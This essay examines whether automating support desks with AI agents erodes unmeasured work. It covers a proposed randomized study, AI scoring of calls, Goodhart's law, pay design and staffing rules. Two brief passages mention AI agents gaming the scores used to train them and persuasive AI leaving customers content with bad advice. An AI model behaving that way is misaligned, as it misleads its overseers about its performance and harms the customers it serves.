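This reply works well for much of what a support desk does, since customers usually find out whether the company helped them. It is much weaker for Christiano's examples. Residents who rely on crime figures can't easily tell whether crime has fallen or the police have stopped recording it, and a persuasive AI system may leave customers satisfied with bad advice. The reply also depends on customers having money and alternatives, and Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this will last.

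None of the three arguments rests on data showing that such a decline has begun. The corrections at Commonwealth Bank and in the Robodebt affair give some support to Kulveit and colleagues' argument, because they came from staff, a union and courts, all of which had power because each organisation still had to answer to people.

### A study that would settle it

A decisive study would introduce AI at different times in different places, secretly test the unmeasured work before and after, and follow similar units that have not automated. Researchers have so far done these things only separately.

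Researchers could study this at a company with 60 support desks, each with its own engineers. They would randomly choose when each desk gets AI agents during an 18-month rollout. From six months before the rollout until the study ends, people posing as customers would contact every desk. One would ask the same question twice in a week, another would say her husband has just died, and three more would report the same unusual fault on the same morning. The researchers would record whether anyone notices the first customer's confusion, gives the widow some time or warns the engineers. Staff would have agreed to occasional tests but wouldn't know which contacts were tests, and managers wouldn't see the results.

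Suppose desks pass on 50% of the planted faults before the change. After automation, the desks using AI pass on 35%. Desks still waiting for AI fall to 45% over the same months because the company has frozen hiring. Automation therefore caused 10 percentage points of the 15-point fall, since the other 5 would have happened anyway.

Two further comparisons would test the rest of the claim. Half of the automated desks could keep all their staff for a year while the others cut jobs as usual, which would separate the effect of the software from that of layoffs. Researchers could then show the test results to half of the managers. If only those managers fix the problem, the loss had lasted because nobody could see it. If they do nothing, they may think the work isn't worth its cost, or their own targets may give them no reason to care.

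The study would need to last at least three years, because neglect can take as long to appear as it did among the British doctors. To test whether expertise declines, it should also record which experienced colleagues each new worker learns from, as Ide recommends, and how well the new workers later handle difficult cases.

No published study seems to do all this. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied a gradual introduction with a comparison group, but they used no hidden tests, and the AI they studied only assisted staff. Hong, Hossain and colleagues used secret inspections, but they changed pay rather than machinery. The surveys of Japanese nursing homes tracked care as robots arrived, but the timing of the robots' arrival was not random and there were no hidden tests.

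Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Twenty test contacts a month at each of 60 desks for three and a half years comes to 50,400 contacts, which would cost about $500,000 at $10 each. It may be harder to find a company willing to let outsiders test the work it doesn't measure and publish the results.

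## Can unmeasured work be protected, by measuring it or by other means?

A firm that wants to keep its unmeasured work can start measuring it, let people judge it, or leave it unscored and protect the staff and time it needs. If any of these works at a reasonable price, firms can automate without neglecting that work.

### Scoring every conversation

Until recently, a manager who wanted to know how staff treated callers had to listen to the calls, and had time for only a few. AI can now read a transcript of every call and score it for tone, accuracy and helpfulness. AI scoring is also cheap. In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) needed grades for thousands of short texts. ChatGPT graded them for $11.67, plus a day of programming. Three graduate students took an average of 54 hours each and cost $6,480.

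Scores that are quick to produce help only if they track what the firm cares about. Singh, Purwar and Srivastava (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation*, had people and AI models score 242 retail and telecoms conversations handled by AI voice agents. A trained person needed about half an hour to score each one. On average, people and models gave similar scores for how efficiently the agent used its turns, but the models' scores for user experience were about twice as high. The models also gave far higher scores for whether the agent had achieved the customer's goal after mishearing something. In the telecoms conversations, their average was roughly four to nine times the human one.

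An AI that doubles every worker's score can still be useful, because the ranking stays the same and the firm can halve the numbers. But Singh and colleagues compared averages, which can't show whether the AI picked out the same bad calls as people. They tested GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, which are well behind today's best models. The researchers work for Sprinklr, which sells customer service software, though they recommend keeping people involved where scoring depends on context.

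AI raters can also fail to distinguish good work from ordinary work. In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025), which used the video game Minecraft, human managers gave their top rating 46% of the time. Two AI raters gave it 1% of the time, and one of them put 88% of the work in the middle category. A support worker who took great care with a caller would gain little from such ratings.

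Agreement with human raters is only an indirect test of the scores, because a person reading a transcript may also misjudge whether the problem was solved. The desk can compare its scores with later events. If 10% of customers with high-scoring calls ring again about the same problem, compared with 30% of those with low-scoring calls, the scores contain useful information about whether problems were solved. If the figure is 20% for both groups, the scores probably measure only how pleasant the call sounded.

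### When the score becomes a target

The desk should repeat that comparison after it starts rewarding people for high scores, because the relationship may change. This risk is known as Goodhart's law, and its best-known wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart's original point, made in 1975 about monetary policy, was that a statistical regularity tends to break down once somebody uses it for control.

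Suppose 100 calls a month get a high score for warmth, and in 90 of them the caller was calmer by the end. The desk then introduces a bonus for warmth. Staff discover that saying "I completely understand how you feel" raises the score, and soon 200 calls a month score highly, 110 of them with a calmer caller. The bonus has helped, but the reports show a gain of 100 calls when the real gain is 20. The share of high-scoring calls that end with a calmer caller has fallen from 90% to 55%.

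AI agents may also learn to game any score that developers use to train them. A firm can reduce this risk by checking the agents with a test that was not used in training.

People may also work differently when they know that AI will judge them. In November 2024 Almog and colleagues paid 208 online workers to write captions for 20 pictures, with a $1 bonus for each caption that ranked in the top 30%. They told about half the workers that ChatGPT would choose the winners and the rest that a graduate student would. The criteria were the same for both groups.

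The workers who expected ChatGPT to judge their captions wrote longer ones, averaging 251 characters instead of 229, and spent less time on each. Among captions of the same length, theirs were slightly worse, whether people or AI did the grading. Their captions were not necessarily worse on average, since the longer ones may have had other merits. These workers were also nearly twice as likely to use outside tools, which the researchers detected mainly by checking for pasted text. They apparently thought an AI judge would reward quantity.

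Scores are therefore safer for finding problems than for setting pay. A supervisor can use low scores to choose which calls to listen to, and staff then gain less by tailoring their calls to what the software measures.

Scoring is most useful for the automated task itself, because AI agents leave a complete record of what they wrote. It can also cover the calls that staff still take. It is much less useful for the wider organisation, since software can't score a warning that nobody sent to the engineers.

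### Taking a count away

A firm can sometimes improve work by measuring less. *Missing the forest for the trees* (Dadon and Zultan, 2023) reports an experiment in which 166 students played managers and workers. Workers had a minute to solve as many sums as they could, and only correct answers earned the manager money. The manager then saw a number and decided how large a bonus to pay.

Half the time, that number was the true count of correct answers. Otherwise it was random, and the manager couldn't tell which it was. In one version, the random number lay between 1 and 7, and in the other, between 1 and the number of answers the worker had submitted. In the second version, a worker who submitted 13 answers instead of 7 therefore raised the average random number from 4 to 7, even if the extra six answers were wrong.

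Workers submitted about three more answers when the total mattered, and got about 0.35 fewer right, a loss of around 8%. Dadon and Zultan explain this by which sums workers chose to solve. Even a conscientious worker should skip a sum that takes too long, because an easier one may come next. Let e be the time needed to judge how hard a sum is, as a fraction of the time the hardest sum takes to solve. In their model, the worker should solve a sum only if it takes less than

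√(2e) when the manager's number reflects only correct answers

(√(8e + 1) − 1) / 2 when it also reflects the total

If the hardest sum takes 10 seconds and judging a sum takes 0.8 seconds, these limits are 4 seconds and 1.4 seconds. With the 1.4-second limit, the worker skips many sums worth solving. The students did skip more sums when the total mattered, and weaker evidence suggests that they chose less carefully which ones to skip.

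The effect on correct answers was clear only when the total stopped mattering halfway through the session. The number of correct answers didn't fall significantly when the total began to matter at that point instead. The experiment therefore supports removing a bad count more strongly than it supports not introducing one.

Automation removes this kind of count from the support desk, because staff no longer have ticket totals. This helps the work people still do, as long as the firm doesn't start counting calls per hour instead.

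### Paying for several things

The law firm whose partners concentrated on billable hours changed its pay plan in June 2007. According to Bartel, Cardiff-Hicks and Shaw (2017), in *Incentives for Lawyers*, team leaders had received 30% to 50% of the revenue from the hours they billed, and the firm cut this to 15%. It raised their salaries and added a bonus for leadership, assessed partly by figures and partly by opinion. Training and mentoring counted for 20% of the bonus and helping to run the firm for 15%. The rest depended on the firm's reputation and its commercial and financial success.

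Leaders' non-billable time rose by 7 hours a month, or 33%, and their billable time seems to have fallen by about as much. They passed work to their associates, who each billed about 9 more hours a month. Leaders' total pay didn't change detectably. The associates' extra revenue exceeded their extra pay, so the firm gained in the short run.

These figures don't show that juniors got more mentoring. Associates' non-billable hours didn't rise, although time spent being mentored would often count as non-billable. Leaders may have taught associates while working on cases, or may have spent the extra hours at conferences. The firm also changed everyone's pay at once, so there was no comparison group. Bartel and colleagues could not estimate the effect on long-run profit.

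Judging people by opinion has drawbacks too. IZA World of Labor notes that senior managers have to collect and weigh the views of many colleagues. Staff also have a reason to spend time pleasing whoever assesses them, and morale can suffer if they think the assessment is unfair.

A long list of measures leaves less room for favouritism. Griffith and Neely (2008), in *Incentives and Managerial Experience in Multi-Task Teams*, studied a British distributor of heating and plumbing products that had paid branch bonuses out of profit. In August 2002 one division switched to a balanced scorecard, which judges performance on many indicators. The firm planned 17 indicators, including customer retention and staff satisfaction, but used only 16 because it failed to collect adequate data on personal development, the hard-to-measure work that the missing indicator was meant to protect.

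The indicators had equal weight. A branch earned three points for a green grade, one and a half for amber and none for red, and each point was worth £1 a month to each branch worker. Each worker therefore earned £3 a month more when any red grade turned green, whatever the change was worth to the branch. One manager described working on the indicators that were easy to influence and leaving the others.

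Griffith and Neely compared each branch with the nearest one in a division that had kept the old scheme. Monthly sales rose by more than £8,000 a branch, from a base of roughly £150,000. Costs rose too, so trading profit did not improve significantly. The scheme cost about £500,000 to set up, and the firm suspended it after two years.

Branches with experienced managers did gain. Interviews suggest that the indicator was most useful where staff already did the unmeasured work of knowing their customers. A manager could see from it that customer retention had fallen, but not which customers had stopped coming. One experienced manager relied on counter staff who had worked there for years and would mention that "we haven't seen Brian".

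Broader rewards can protect unmeasured work in the jobs people keep, and a bonus for mentoring might also help the wider organisation. These rewards don't directly affect the automated task, because an AI agent has no pay to adjust.

### Making people repair their own faults

Safelite protected the quality of its windscreen installations without scoring it, by making fitters repair their own bad work. Lazear (1996) explains in *Performance Pay and Productivity* that most faults soon showed up as broken glass, and the company knew who had fitted each windscreen. The fitter did the repair unpaid and had to pay for the new glass.

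Fitters earned about $20 a windscreen. Suppose hurrying saved a fitter time worth $5 but raised the chance of a breakage by 10 percentage points. If each breakage cost the fitter $100 for new glass and time worth $20, hurrying would cost an average of $12 to save $5.

In another version of Safelite's rule, the company assigned the unpaid repair to a random fitter in the same shop. The others knew who was at fault and pressed that fitter to improve or leave. The rule was cheap to run because the company already tracked installations by computer, initially for purposes such as stock control.

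A firm could use the same idea for its AI agents. Under the contract, the supplier could earn nothing for a ticket if the customer returns with the same problem within a month, and have to pay for the staff time needed to fix it. Unlike a bonus for staff, this would protect the automated task. However, the supplier would then gain from making it harder for customers to return, so the firm would have to keep control of how customers contact it.

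The rule works only when a fault appears soon and can be traced to whoever caused it. On the support desk, a customer who gives up never reopens the ticket, and if the engineers don't get a warning, nobody can say who should have sent it. Even when both conditions hold, the rule may not cover the whole job. Hejazi, Silverman and Perekoppi, in *The High Quality of Piece Rate*, found that technicians on piece rates at a home energy company worked faster than hourly staff and had similar defect rates, but did worse in other ways.

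### Guarding the people and the time

Where unmeasured work is valuable enough, a flat wage can be best because it gives workers no reward for shifting effort to measured work. The firm can still dismiss the people who do the unmeasured work, unless a minimum staffing rule prevents it.

The strongest evidence for such rules comes from hospitals. In 2016 the Australian state of Queensland began requiring certain hospitals to have, on average, at least one nurse for every four patients during the day and one for every seven at night. Matthew McHugh and colleagues (2021) compared 27 of these hospitals with 28 that the rule didn't cover. The odds that a patient would die within 30 days fell by 11% in the hospitals under the rule and did not fall in the others. They estimated that shorter stays and fewer readmissions saved more than twice what the extra nurses cost.

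California's older nurse-staffing rule had less encouraging results. Andrew Cook and colleagues (2012) found that it increased the number of nurses per patient in hospitals that had been below the minimum, but that the patient outcomes they studied improved no more there than in other hospitals. Neither study was a randomised trial, and the benefit of an extra nurse probably depends on how short-staffed the ward was.

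Minimum staffing rules can also create a new multitask problem. Min Chen and David Grabowski (2015) studied increases in these minimums for nursing homes in California and Ohio. Nursing hours per resident rose by 5% and serious violations fell. But the rules treated all direct care staff alike and ignored support staff, so homes used more aides relative to trained nurses and cut support staff. The United States adopted a national minimum for nursing homes in 2024, but a federal court in Texas struck down its main requirements a year later, and Congress postponed enforcement until 2034.

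Other rules protect access to a person. EU data protection law lets people ask for human review of many fully automated decisions that seriously affect them. Since June 2026, EU rules on financial services sold at a distance have let customers dealing with chatbots or similar tools ask for a person before they sign a contract and, in justified cases, afterwards. Spain passed a law in December 2025 that requires large companies to let customers speak to a person on request.

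These rights address losses within the automated task, but only for customers who realise they need help. A customer who believes a chatbot's wrong answer won't ask to speak to a person.

The person also needs time and authority. Since 2025, California has required that a licensed professional, not software alone, decide whether a health insurer may refuse treatment as medically unnecessary. A firm can comply with such a rule on paper without giving the professional time to examine each case, and the rule then does little good. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna, an American insurer, had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report.

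### A plan for the support desk

Suppose AI agents now close all the desk's tickets. The desk could combine several of these protections.

| Where the loss could happen | Protection | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The automated tickets | Software scores every conversation, a supervisor reads the worst and a random few, and customers can reach a person at any point | A polite wrong answer scores well and the customer never complains |
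| The jobs people keep | At least six staff on flat pay, with no ranking by calls per hour | Staff have time for callers but use it badly |
| The wider organisation | Two hours a week each for reading closed tickets, alongside new colleagues | Nobody recognises the pattern that matters |

The agents should also pass some customers to a person without being asked, for example when someone repeats a question or mentions a death, because a customer like the widow might not know that she can ask for one.

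With six staff, the desk keeps its original 200 hours a week for unmeasured work even if checking the agents takes 40. The reading time would use 12 of those hours.

Reading tickets at random would seldom replace the old warnings to engineers. At two minutes a ticket, 12 hours of reading covers 360 tickets, or 12% of the total if the agents close 3,000 a week. When three customers report the same odd error, the chance that the sample includes at least two of their tickets is only about 4%. The desk would do better to have software group similar complaints from all 3,000 tickets and have someone who knows the product read the groups. Random reading is still useful for training and for noticing problems the software was not set up to find.

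Keeping six staff instead of four costs an extra $1,600 a week, at $800 each. The desk's figures may not show a return on that money for a long time, if ever. A new finance director could cut the two extra jobs in the next budget, unless a law, a union agreement or a customer's contract sets a minimum staffing level.
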